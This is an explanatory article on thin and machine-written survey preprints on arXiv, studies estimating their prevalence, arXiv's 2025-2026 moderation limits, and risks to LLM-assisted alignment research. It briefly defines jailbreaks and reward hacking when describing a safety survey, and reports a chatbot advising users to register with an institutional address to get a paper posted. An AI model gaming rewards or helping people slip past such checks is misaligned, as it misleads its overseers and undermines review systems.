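# Low-quality survey preprints and the reliability of literature-based alignment research

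## Survey papers, preprints and research that starts from the literature

A survey paper, also called a review paper, summarises and organises existing research instead of reporting new results. People who are new to a subject often start with one, since a single survey may stand in for a hundred papers or more. Surveys used to take a long time to write. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, can now draft one in minutes. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) compared AI-generated surveys to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so many requests that real visitors cannot get through.

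Language models also read surveys. Researchers use these models to search and write up the literature, and some experimental systems then do their own research. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI models behave as intended, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes research agents that start from a survey built by four "librarian" agents. If such systems rely on poor surveys, their research could be worse, and the cause may go unnoticed.

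### What a good survey does

*African Primary Care Research*, a 2014 guide to reviewing medical literature, describes how beginners progress from listing studies one after another to grouping them by date or topic. They then learn to judge how good the evidence is and what it means for the question at hand, and finally to use the studies to support an argument. Suppose ten papers test a method for making a chatbot more honest. A list would show only that the papers exist. Grouping them might show that eight used small models. Judging their evidence might show that only two compared the method with leaving the chatbot alone, and that those two disagree, which someone deciding whether to use the method needs to know.

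The 2013 guide *Ten Simple Rules for Writing a Literature Review* sets a similar standard: a review should give readers a rough idea of a field's main achievements, debates and open questions. For computer science, Lin and colleagues also ask for accurate references that credit both founding and recent work, and a new taxonomy, or set of categories for sorting that work. Requiring a new taxonomy seems debatable, since an existing one may be right.

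A thin survey, whether a person or an AI wrote it, lists papers without comparing, testing or explaining them. The news site 404 Media reported that staff at arXiv, a preprint server on which AI researchers rely heavily, complained in 2025 of submissions that were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Lin and colleagues cite several suspect surveys on vision transformers, a type of image-processing model, which all divided the field into much the same sections on architectures and applications. They suggest that an expert might have sorted the models by how each one saves computation. The editors of the new Alignment Journal similarly reject "surveys without deep synthesis" before review, but will accept synthesis that brings insight.

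Some lists are still useful. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is, by its own description, "substantially a list of lists". It organises 800 links, and the team spent only about two hours on each entry. But they sorted the work by research agenda, attached published critiques to many of the agendas and recorded what had not worked. The review is a good way to find out who works on a problem, but readers who want to know whether a method works need to look beyond it.

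### Machine-written, unreviewed and poor

A survey can be machine-written, lack peer review, or be poor, and any of these can occur without the others. Complaints about AI "slop" tend to treat them as one fault.

People also write poor reviews without AI. *SANRA* (Baethge, Goldbeck-Wood and Mertens, 2019) presents a scale for rating narrative reviews, the ordinary kind that follows no formal search protocol. The scale gives zero to two points for each of six items, including the quality of the references, the reasoning and the description of the literature search. When *Beyond the p Value Dichotomy*, a 2026 review of statistical methods, applied the scale to the narrative reviews it covered, the totals looked respectable, between 8 and 11 out of 12. But none of the reviews got full marks for describing the literature search, and half scored zero, so readers of that half cannot tell what the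 search left out.

A survey can be good without peer review, as Arb's list shows. Machine-written text can also be peer reviewed. The editors of the Alignment Journal intend to let authors and reviewers make full use of language models, while holding both responsible for what they submit. arXiv also lets authors use such tools if they report significant use and take responsibility for every error.

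Lin and colleagues list disordered outlines, borrowed categories and references that do not fit as faults of suspected machine-written surveys. These findings need careful interpretation because formulaic text is part of what raises the suspicion. A good survey that a model drafted and an expert corrected would probably never enter their sample.

### What a preprint server checks

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before, or without, peer review, in which other specialists read and criticise a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. arXiv instead uses moderators, who briefly check that a submission is on topic and of an acceptable kind. They are volunteers with advanced degrees in the subject, and they can move a paper to another category or flag one that seems to lack originality or scholarly interest. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of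 the job, a typical day may mean screening ten papers in about ten minutes, and if a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes online. A minute per paper is too little time to follow a proof, rerun an experiment or look up two hundred references.

Other servers work similarly. SocArXiv takes reviews and essays as well as original research, and expects to post papers within three days. Its *Moderation Policy* states that the server does no peer review.

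arXiv's light moderation worked tolerably for decades because a specialist can learn a lot from a glance. In *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, Singh (2025) interviewed Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991. Ginsparg describes the filter as "career review" more than peer review, because the moderator looks for signs that the author knows the field and its methods. Good prose used to be one of those signs, but language models can now produce it, so a moderator may find the flaw in a paper only by trying to follow its logic. Ginsparg also mentions content-free surveys as a way of padding a CV. A thin survey probably gets past moderators more easily than a bad experiment, since it contains no result that could look wrong at a glance.

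Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science category has taken surveys only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). However, papers already announced remain part of arXiv's permanent record.

### Why alignment research needs unreviewed sources

Restricting a review system to peer-reviewed sources would exclude much of the alignment literature, including many primary sources. A primary source is the paper, report or post that first set out a result or argument, and it may well be a preprint. A survey is not a primary source for the findings it summarises, even if it is peer-reviewed.

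In April 2026, the founders of the Alignment Journal wrote that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment, that machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in what models can do, and that workshops filter papers poorly. Much alignment research therefore appears as preprints, technical reports from laboratories and posts on sites such as the Alignment Forum, where researchers comment on one another's ideas. Publication there is very fast, but reviewing is informal and uneven. A few pieces draw deep scrutiny, while work outside the most popular often lacks deep review by experts. The founders have a reason to emphasise the faults of other venues because they are promoting their own journal.

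Others report the same habits, however. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a study of the alignment literature, says that this literature is hard to sample partly because many researchers upload work quickly to arXiv and avoid peer review. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests, now contain a large part of the company's public safety work. The new journal could not fill the gap at once either. In the second half of 2026 it was only beginning to invite selected papers, and it generally requires authors to have posted a preprint first.

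A survey can include preprints without treating them as equal to peer-reviewed work. In *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization*, Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues (2026) surveyed systems that let people work with charts and maps in ordinary language. They considered preprints because landmark papers in a fast-moving field may never go to peer review. They screened the preprints as they did everything else, dropped those below the standard of their usual venues and marked the ones they kept. They kept three of 78 arXiv papers, but the screening removed irrelevant papers as well as weak ones, so the share rejected is not a measure of preprint quality.

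### How a language model reviews a literature

In an LLM-assisted literature review, a language model searches for, selects, reads or summarises the papers. The six steps are framing a query, then retrieving, ranking, reading, summarising and citing papers. A deep research agent, a language model that searches the web over many steps and writes a report with citations, may do all of this alone. Arb's team instead gave the model one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, according to their *Methodology* page. A thin survey could do damage at any of the six steps, though most of what follows is based on plausible mechanisms rather than measurements.

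The results of a literature search depend on the wording of the query. Arb's team collected arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, including "steerability" because some academics prefer that word. They also searched for "alignment" by itself and had to remove papers on sequence indexing, an unrelated subject. Survey authors tend to fill their abstracts with a field's standard terms, so a query that uses those terms finds surveys easily but can miss a primary source whose authors coined their own term.

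A literature search returns a limited number of papers, and the number depends partly on the tool. Brossier and colleagues got different results from arXiv's website and its API, though both search the same collection. Because the number is limited, near-duplicate reviews can crowd out other papers. If a search returns twenty papers and six are near-copies of one another, fourteen places remain for everything else. Lin and colleagues found more than five review papers on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, within about a month.

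The search tool then ranks the candidates, commonly by how closely they match the question and sometimes by date or citations. A broad question resembles a survey's title more than a narrow experiment's, which gives the survey an advantage whatever its quality. If citations also count, papers that are already widely cited can rank higher and gain still more citations. Lin and colleagues fear that machine-written surveys will cite each other and rise in the rankings while founding papers fall, but they did not measure this. Good papers can also drop out for reasons unrelated to surveys. Arb's team found that their model's relevance filter left systematic omissions, and they ended up going through the filtered links by hand.

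At the reading step, a system may see the full text or only the abstract. Papers with little substance look best in their abstracts, as Ginsparg observed of arXiv's moderators. It is also tempting to rely on surveys, because processing one survey of a hundred papers takes far less work than processing the hundred papers. Brossier and colleagues instead had two people judge the relevance of every paper and a third settle disagreements. They excluded surveys from the papers they analysed, but used earlier surveys to see what others had covered.

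Summarising a summary loses detail. The original experimenters may have written that a training method reduced deception in one small model on one test. A thin survey may keep only the claim that the method reduces deception, and a language model that reads nothing else cannot recover those conditions. Repetition makes this worse, because the same sentence in five surveys can be mistaken for five separate findings. Lin and colleagues compared the reference lists of ten recent surveys on one machine learning topic and found that pairs shared 60 to 70 percent of their references on average. They suspect a common machine origin but concede that the overlap does not prove it. Careful human authors would also overlap on a topic with a few central papers, and in either case the tenth survey adds little to the first nine.

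In the last step, citation, a system may credit a survey with somebody else's result, or copy a reference from it without opening the work. Copying references this way can pass on a phantom citation, a reference to a work that does not exist. In the comments under the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a reader from AE Studio, one of the organisations it covers, reported that three of the studio's listed outputs had correct links but invented titles. A listed critique of the studio seemed not to exist, and its web address was an obvious placeholder. Arb's team had written the review themselves, using language models for chores such as extracting titles and formatting, and had asked ten friends and then fifty researchers to look it over. The errors got past these checks, but one reader's report about one section is not evidence of the error rate elsewhere.

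A survey can also help at each of these steps if the system uses it to find primary sources. *African Primary Care Research* advises reviewers to obtain those sources. A system that follows a survey's references, then reads and cites the originals, avoids most of the damage, but it still misses any paper the survey omits.

### From many thin surveys to worse research

The worry about thin surveys and automated research is a chain of four claims:

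1. Thin surveys are numerous.
2. Other authors cite them.
3. Literature-review systems rely on them.
4. Research conclusions get worse as a result.

Each link needs its own evidence. A preprint server could hold thousands of thin surveys that nobody opens. Authors might cite them for convenience in a paper's opening paragraph, while review systems use the primary sources. A system might take its starting ideas from a thin survey and still reach a sound conclusion, because it then ran an experiment and the bad ideas failed. A later link can also hold when an earlier one doesn't. A search tool can retrieve a survey that nobody has ever cited, and one misleading survey at the top of the right search could do harm even if such papers were rare.

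Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Counting papers with "survey" in the title measures how many surveys there are, and a detector of machine-written text estimates how many of them a machine wrote, but somebody has to read the surveys to find out how many are thin. Citation counts need a comparison, since a survey may be cited often because it is useful. To show that a research system relies on thin surveys, an investigator has to trace which sources shaped its text, because the reference list may include works that made no difference to it. The claim about conclusions needs an experiment in which the same system answers the same question with and without the thin surveys, and its answers are checked against something already known.

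## Two attempts to count surveys and machine-written surveys on arXiv

Two studies are relevant to the claim that there are many thin surveys. Both counted surveys among arXiv's computer science papers and estimated how many a language model had written. Neither rated a representative sample of surveys for quality.

### What a search of titles found

Lin and colleagues collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 whose titles contained words such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy". The yearly number rose throughout, and faster from about 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The papers' average scores on an open-source detector of machine-written text also rose after 2022.

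Filtering by title words can pick up studies of code review or product reviews, which are not surveys, and it misses surveys with other titles. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) instead used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract, and estimated 16,834 computer science reviews for 2023 and 2024 alone. Its category is wider because it includes position papers, which argue for a view, but the difference from the title-based count still shows how much the result depends on the definition.

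By Elazar and Antoniak's estimates, computer science reviews on arXiv grew more slowly than other papers between 2023 and 2025. Reviews rose by two-thirds, from 7,276 to 12,133, while other papers doubled, from 69,182 to 141,775, so reviews fell from 9.5% of the total to 7.9%. arXiv's restriction on surveys, which took effect at the end of October 2025, may explain part of the fall, but the share had already slipped to 9.2% in 2024. For these years at least, what Lin and colleagues call an explosion of surveys looks like part of a larger increase in papers of all kinds. Readers still have many more surveys to get through, and their reading time has not grown to match.

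Lin and colleagues also counted "abnormal" authors, who posted more than three surveys in one month with fewer than two collaborators. Their number also rose every year. Few people can write four good surveys in a month, so the measure is a reasonable sign of haste. But it depends on telling authors apart, which is hard from names alone. When Elazar and Antoniak checked 20 author profiles in OpenAlex, a free online catalogue of scholarly works, they found errors in nine, mostly because the catalogue had merged people with similar names. Lin and colleagues do not explain how they handled shared names. Their measure also misses anyone who posts a single machine-written survey.

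To check whether the rise depended on the choice of detector, the team tried two others, DeTeCtive and MAGE. Both showed faster growth after 2022. MAGE's figure grew by 71% from 2022 to 2023, compared with 19% the year before. Both also showed growth before ChatGPT existed, including 23% from 2020 to 2021 by DeTeCtive. The paper does not make clear whether these figures are counts of flagged papers or average scores. If they are counts, part of the pre-ChatGPT growth reflects a larger number of surveys. If they are averages, the detectors were probably responding to something besides machine writing. The team did not run any detector on ordinary research papers, so its data cannot show whether surveys changed more than the rest of the literature.

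### Do surveys now repeat one another?

Lin and colleagues sampled several surveys on similar topics from each year and compared their reference lists. These surveys shared less than 40% of their references before 2022 and more than 60% afterwards, while two arbitrary surveys shared under 1%. The Jaccard index, which is the number of works in both lists divided by the number in at least one, rose from below 0.3 to above 0.5. This is the same evidence on a different scale. For example, two surveys that each cite 100 works and share 67 cite 133 different works in total, which gives an index of about 0.5.

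The abstracts also grew more alike. The team compared them by turning each one into a list of numbers with an embedding model. The average similarity rose from 0.60 in 2022 to 0.84 in 2023, then fell to 0.80 in 2024.

Lin and colleagues sampled only "several" papers a year, and they don't give the exact number or the topics. Two surveys of jailbreaks will resemble each other more than two surveys of machine learning in medicine, so choosing slightly narrower topics in 2023 could have produced much of the jump.

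Even a large sample would not rule out another explanation, which is that new topics have few papers to cite. Suppose 250 papers exist on a subject and two authors each independently cite 100 of them at random. They will share about 40. If only 150 papers exist, they will share about 67. That difference is as large as the change Lin and colleagues report, and it does not depend on machine writing. Many surveys since 2022 cover subjects such as language model agents, on which little research existed a few years earlier. A better test would compare surveys from before and after 2022 on equally new topics.

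The "survey paper DDoS attack" of the paper's title is therefore more an argument than a measurement, and Lin and colleagues published it as one, in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They argue that attention and peer-review capacity are limited, so large numbers of poor surveys keep researchers from finding the insight they are looking for. Testing this would require measuring the effect on readers, such as how long they take to find a good survey on a crowded topic. The growth in numbers is consistent with the claim, but it is also consistent with most readers opening the best-known survey and ignoring the rest.

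### How Elazar and Antoniak detected machine-written papers

In a study posted in January 2026 and revised in September, Elazar and Antoniak tested arXiv's stated reason for its restriction, the prevalence of machine-written reviews. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they compared reviews with other papers, so they had to tell the two apart as well as detect machine-written text.

They identified reviews by giving Gemma 2, a Google model with downloadable weights, each paper's title and abstract. They tested it on papers that two people had labelled by hand, half containing words such as "survey" and half containing words such as "empirical". On 140 test papers, Gemma found 91.2% of the reviews, and 92.9% of the papers it labelled as reviews were reviews.

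They then used two detectors. The Alpha estimator measures how often various adjectives occur in a whole group of abstracts and calculates what mixture of human and machine text would best explain those frequencies, without classifying individual papers. Pangram is a commercial classifier that labels each text separately. Elazar and Antoniak counted an abstract as machine-written even if Pangram labelled it only "Possibly AI". To save money, they ran Pangram on 100 papers a month, so its computer science results for 2025 cover 1,200 papers, of which only about 95 were reviews.

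To measure how often the detectors were wrong, they ran both on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before language models were in wide use. Pangram flagged none of them. Alpha estimated the machine-written share at 1.9% for ordinary papers and 13.1% for reviews, perhaps because survey authors already used words like "comprehensive" often before ChatGPT. Since Alpha's error rate is higher for reviews, its raw figures would exaggerate how far reviews differ from other papers.

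### Correcting for false positives

Elazar and Antoniak therefore applied the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, a formula from epidemiology for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

corrected rate = (apparent rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

The false positive rate is the share of human-written papers that the detector counts as machine-written. The false negative rate is the share of machine-written papers that it misses. Elazar and Antoniak assume the false negative rate is zero. Suppose Alpha, which has a false positive rate of 13.1%, gives an apparent rate of 40% for a group of reviews. The corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.131) / 0.869, or about 31%. In a group of 1,000 reviews, about 310 would be machine-written. The detector would also wrongly count 13.1% of the other 690, about 90 papers, which brings the apparent total to 400.

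Elazar and Antoniak's corrected Alpha rates for 2023 are 12.9% for reviews and 6.2% for other papers. Reversing the correction formula gives uncorrected rates of about 24% and 8%, so more than half of the apparent gap came from the detector's errors.

Both assumptions behind the correction could be wrong. If Alpha missed a tenth of machine-written reviews, the corrected rate in the example would be 35% instead of 31%. The false positive rate may also have changed since 2022. People who read a lot of machine-written prose may pick up its vocabulary, in which case the formula subtracts too little.

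The classifier that identifies reviews also makes mistakes, and Elazar and Antoniak did not correct for them. The test scores imply that Gemma wrongly labelled four of 83 ordinary papers as reviews, or 4.8%. Because ordinary papers far outnumber reviews, at that rate about 7,000 of the 12,133 reviews estimated for 2025 would be something else. The real error rate is probably lower, because the test deliberately included many papers with words such as "survey" in them, which are easy to mistake for reviews, and four errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Still, the true number of reviews could be well below the estimate. The gap in machine writing between reviews and other papers could then be wider than reported, since mislabelled ordinary papers make the review group look more like the rest.

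### Higher rates among reviews, higher numbers elsewhere

Each method gave reviews a higher rate of machine-written text than other computer science papers.

| Method | Reviews, 2023 | Reviews, 2025 | Other papers, 2023 | Other papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha on abstracts, corrected | 12.9% | 28.2% | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Pangram on abstracts | 7.4% | 43.3% | 2.7% | 23.3% |
| Pangram on full texts | – | 26% | – | 16% |

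Both detectors show a rise in the rate for reviews between 2023 and 2025, but Alpha's figure roughly doubled while Pangram's rose almost sixfold. Pangram's 2025 sample includes only about 95 reviews, so its rate for that year has a rough 95% confidence interval of 33% to 53%, still clearly above the 23.3% for other papers.

The full-text figures are lower partly because Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text only where it had already flagged the abstract. Of these 430 papers, it flagged the full text of 33 of 65 reviews and 216 of 365 others. Many authors apparently used a model for the abstract and wrote most of the paper themselves. The method misses papers with a human-written abstract and a machine-written body, so 26% and 16% are minimum estimates of what Pangram would flag. The 26% is also based on only about 25 papers. Elazar and Antoniak could not examine papers that arXiv's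 moderators had rejected, so the rates among submissions may be higher still.

Most machine-written papers are not reviews, even though the rate is higher among reviews. In 2025 there were 11.7 other papers for every review, and a review was about 1.9 times as likely to have a flagged abstract. Dividing 11.7 by 1.9 gives a little over six flagged papers outside the review category for every flagged review. Elazar and Antoniak themselves count "almost six times" as many machine-written papers outside the category as inside it.

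The study's Alpha counts are consistent with its stated percentages, but its Pangram counts for 2025 are lower than the percentages imply. Multiplying 12,133 reviews by 43.3% gives about 5,254, but the study reports 4,783. For other papers, 141,775 times 23.3% gives about 33,034, but the study reports 26,801.

| Estimate of machine-written papers, 2025 | Reviews | Other papers | Other papers per review |
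|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, as printed | 3,420 | 26,736 | 7.8 |
| Pangram, as printed | 4,783 | 26,801 | 5.6 |
| Pangram, abstract rates times totals | 5,254 | 33,034 | 6.3 |
| Pangram, full-text rates times totals | 3,155 | 22,684 | 7.2 |

The study does not explain the mismatch. The rates are probably more accurate, because they come closer to the total that Pangram flagged, which was 437 of the 3,600 papers sampled from 2023 to 2025. The stated rates for 2023 and 2025, combined with the printed counts for 2024, imply about 415 flagged papers, while the printed counts alone imply about 355. The main conclusion holds with either set of figures, since the ratio stays between roughly 5.6 and 7.8.

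Elazar and Antoniak conclude that restricting reviews leaves most machine-written papers untouched. That seems right if the aim is to save moderators' time, but readers may care instead about how much harm a paper does. Lin and colleagues argue that a poor survey can do more harm than a weak research paper because it misleads a wider audience, and counting papers can't show whether they are right.

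### Counting surveys of AI safety

Elazar and Antoniak also looked up the subject of each paper in OpenAlex. Papers under the label "Safety Research" had the highest share of reviews of any subject they list, 59.7%, and Pangram flagged 15.9% of them. These figures may not describe AI safety research.

The label is much older and broader than that. OpenAlex's *Topics* explains that the catalogue sorts works into about 4,500 topics, grouped under subject categories from Scopus, a commercial index of research. "Safety Research" is one of those categories. In a list of the codes from CNR, Italy's National Research Council, it is number 3311, next to sociology and political science and just before transportation. One of its topics, *Safety Education and Curriculum Development*, covers traffic accidents, pedestrian safety and fire safety. The computer science papers with this label probably have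 more to do with AI's effects on society than with fire safety, but Elazar and Antoniak do not list them, and a technical paper on making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests may well have a different label.

The labels were also unreliable. OpenAlex replaced its classifier in October 2026, after Elazar and Antoniak finished their revision. On OpenAlex's own test, the old classifier chose the same main topic as two AI judges for 24.8% of works, compared with 81.7% for the new one. This test favours the new classifier, because it measures how well a topic fits the title and abstract, while the old one was trained to predict which papers cite each other. The old classifier did better on arXiv papers, where its broad field matched the authors' category 75% of the time. Elazar and Antoniak checked 20 papers and found two with the wrong topic. The 59.7% would be hard to use even if the labels were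 perfect, because it includes position papers and a subject needed only 100 papers to appear in the list.

There appears to be no published count of surveys on alignment or language model safety. One obstacle is that the field has no agreed boundaries. *How we define ai safety tools*, from ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI research, notes that the leading repositories have no single AI safety category. On arXiv, AI safety papers are spread across categories where the share of reviews varies widely. Elazar and Antoniak classed 5.7% of papers in Machine Learning as reviews, 15.2% in Cryptography and Security, and 49.2% in Computers and Society. Any estimate for AI safety would depend heavily on which categories a researcher included.

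The rate of machine writing also varies by arXiv category. Among reviews, it was highest in Cryptography and Security, where researchers often post work on attacking and protecting language models. Pangram flagged 24.7% of reviews there, compared with 10.9% in Computation and Language. Elazar and Antoniak could not explain the difference. These categories are closer to AI safety than the "Safety Research" label is, but they also cover encryption, malware and many other topics.

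Existing measurements of the field count papers by subject without separating out surveys. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports fast growth from a small base. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and other work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on robustness, defences, control and threats rose from 18% to 60%. The shares for years with fewer than 50 papers are unstable, but a change this large is a good reason to write new surveys. A survey from 2020 would contain little about the attacks and safeguards that researchers now study most.

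Dated examples do show surveys covering the same ground in quick succession. *SurveyBench* (2025), a test of how well language models write surveys, includes in its list of human-written ones *Aligning Large Language Models with Human*, from July 2023. *Large Language Model Alignment*, another survey, followed in September. Four broad surveys of language model safety then appeared within nine months:

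- In July 2024, *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) sorted safety problems by where they arise, including training data, model training and prompting.
- In August, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) divided the subject into the reliability of AI systems, their ethical and social effects, and what it calls "Ecosystemic Safe AI".
- In December, *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reviewed earlier surveys, judged that one of them had a classification too narrow to cover every safety issue, and proposed its own.
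- In April 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) followed models from data through training to deployment. Its references include the September 2023 alignment survey and a June 2024 survey of safeguards.

More have followed. *EvalSafetyGap* (June 2026) covers jailbreaks, which bypass a model's restrictions, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. It connects these failures to flaws in benchmarks and adds an exploratory comparison of ten models.

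Overlap does not make any of these surveys thin. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* describes its search, including how two authors independently screened titles and abstracts, which many reviews don't do. Several of the surveys explain how they differ from earlier ones. Almost all offer a new way of dividing up the field, which Lin and colleagues treat as a mark of a good survey. The new categories may reflect real insight, or they may be there to justify another survey. Telling which would require comparing the surveys closely, and nobody seems to have published even a simpler comparison of their reference lists.

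### Why a detector cannot find thin surveys

Elazar and Antoniak point out that current detectors cannot distinguish a paper that a model wrote from one that a model helped to write. A researcher who is not a native English speaker may do months of careful reading and then ask a model to improve the prose. Pangram could flag that survey but pass a bare list of papers that somebody typed by hand.

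Lin and colleagues offer some evidence linking machine writing with carelessness. They searched surveys for phrases such as "as an AI language model" and found several matches, so some authors had not read their own text closely. They also report that suspect surveys had a less varied vocabulary than surveys they knew people had written. But this difference adds little evidence if they suspected those surveys because the prose was repetitive.

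To estimate how many surveys are thin, specialists would need to read a random sample that included both surveys a detector had flagged and surveys it had not. They should not know which were flagged, because people may mark down text they believe a machine wrote. *SurveyBench* partly meets this need by testing surveys against what readers need, but it tests surveys that language models wrote for the benchmark, not surveys from arXiv. Pangram's 43.3% estimates the share of review abstracts that a model wrote or helped to write, and the share of thin surveys could be higher or lower.

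## arXiv's rule on surveys and its later limits

arXiv restricted surveys before anyone had measured how many were thin. Since 31 October 2025, as *Attention Authors* announced, authors who want to post a survey or position paper in its computer science category have first had to get it through peer review at a journal or conference. In 2026 arXiv added further limits, which apply to papers of every kind.

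### What the October 2025 rule requires

Authors must send proof of acceptance with the paper, and Singh notes that arXiv will probably reject a survey without it. A survey still under review at a journal does not qualify, nor does one accepted only by a workshop. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to conferences, and arXiv considers their reviewing generally less rigorous than ordinary peer review. The founders of the Alignment Journal have made much the same complaint about workshop reviewing.

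arXiv calls this a change of moderation practice, not of policy. Its list of what it usually takes, *Policies for specific content types*, includes research articles, theses, conference proceedings and lecture notes, but not surveys or position papers. Moderators used to accept those at their discretion, according to HKUST Library, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. arXiv had therefore never promised to take surveys, and its moderators have only become stricter about exceptions. To authors the difference probably looks like a formality, because the exceptions had become routine. Elazar and Antoniak's estimate for 2025 works out at about 1,000 computer science reviews and position papers a month.

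### Endorsements, suspensions and a monthly limit

Gault (2026) reports that in January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, had already seen that such an address proved little. Singh recounts that Ginsparg and his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it produced a professional-looking paper with figures and references and advised them to register with an institutional address. Ginsparg also said that most of the extra submissions came from newcomers rather than long-standing contributors, which is a good reason to check newcomers first.

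In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. The evidence could be a citation to a nonexistent source or a leftover chatbot remark, such as an offer to revise a summary. Dietterich argued that readers cannot trust anything in a paper whose authors missed something so obvious, 404 Media reported. After the ban, each new paper by these authors must pass peer review before arXiv will accept it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). In July, Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, he said, only some must submit peer-reviewed work, and three such papers usually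 end the restriction.

arXiv finds these papers with detection software and through readers' complaints. But the ban is aimed at careless authors, and a thin survey need not be careless in this way. If its references are real and its authors have deleted the chatbot's remarks, they have nothing to fear from the ban, however little the survey explains.

Enforcement may also be difficult. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that arXiv would have to judge each case and answer appeals, and that thousands of papers a year may contain invented references. If arXiv punishes only a few of those authors, the rest have little reason to check their work. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin still welcomed the ban because the field has plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them.

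The third measure of 2026 took effect on 1 October. Each person may now submit up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three going through arXiv's process at once. Rejected papers count towards the monthly total. The limit of three dates from 2024, according to a summary by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), so only the monthly limit was new. Before that, moderators decided case by case whether to slow down a prolific author.

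In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of the limit, Boboris (2026) explains that there used to be a practical ceiling on how fast people could write papers, which may no longer hold because of AI. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect from authors who use AI heavily. New versions of existing papers have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version.

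### Forty thousand submissions a month

Boboris gives arXiv's submission figures for three Septembers. Singh reports the figure for September 2025, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives the figure for October 2026, the first month of the new limit.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
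| September 2025 | about 26,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions to arXiv took eight years to double after 2016, then about two years to double again. In 2023 arXiv had 205 moderators and received about 85 submissions per moderator each month. With the same number of moderators, it would be 197 per moderator in September 2026.

Requests for help have grown faster than submissions. arXiv's staff and moderators handled 30,000 support tickets in 2023, an average of 2,500 a month, while the submissions of September 2026 generated almost 9,000. That is 3.6 times as many tickets for 2.3 times as many papers, which suggests that the average paper now takes more work.

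More of the papers are also bad enough to reject. Ginsparg showed Singh a graph of the rejection rate, which was historically low and stable but had climbed sharply since 2023. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the number of papers held back for a closer look had risen faster than the rejection rate. Other servers are having similar trouble. The engineering server engrXiv declined roughly half of its submissions after an influx of papers that sounded plausible but made no technical sense, according to its *wrap of 2025* (2025).

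Submissions in October 2026 were 4.4% higher than in September. They had grown by an average of 3.7% a month over the previous year, so the new limit produced no visible slowdown. October is a day longer, though, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the policy, especially when nobody knows how many papers authors would have submitted without it. But the figures are evidence against the idea that a few very prolific people account for most submissions. If they did, a limit of two papers each should have noticeably reduced the total, unless they found ways around it.

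The 2025 rule on surveys could not have reduced the total much either. A thousand reviews a month is roughly 4% of arXiv's submissions in September 2025. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because Elazar and Antoniak could count only the reviews moderators had accepted. Still, if the rule saves a lot of work, it must be because surveys take longer to judge than other papers.

### The case for leaving surveys to journals

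Surveys plausibly take more time to moderate, because fluent prose can make their faults easy to miss on a quick look. Checking a thousand surveys a month would take 17 hours at a minute each. If a specialist needed two hours to check each one properly, the work would take 2,000 hours a month, enough to occupy about twelve people full-time, and arXiv's moderators are volunteers with other jobs.

In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich complained that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so good papers can wait for days or weeks. Language models have made surveys especially easy to add to this queue, because an author can produce one without running an experiment or proving anything.

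Journals already have editors and reviewers for this work, and Lin and colleagues note that many leading journals welcome surveys. The rule also burdens good authors less than bad ones. Someone with a good survey has to wait for a journal's decision before posting it on arXiv, while someone with an annotated bibliography may never find a respectable journal that will accept it. The rule seems a reasonable way to protect moderators. Whether it also helps readers depends on what happens to the surveys that arXiv turns away, and on how many good ones come out late or not at all.

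### Objections to the rule

arXiv permits authors to write with AI if they disclose it, so machine writing was not by itself the reason for the rule on surveys. The rule would also miss most machine-written papers, since Elazar and Antoniak estimate that there are about six outside the review category for every one inside it. The 2026 limits cover papers of every kind, which suggests that the problem has spread. By October 2026 arXiv was complaining of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who cut one study into several papers. Some people who used to pad their CVs with surveys may have switched to small research papers, though this cannot be determined from arXiv's figures.

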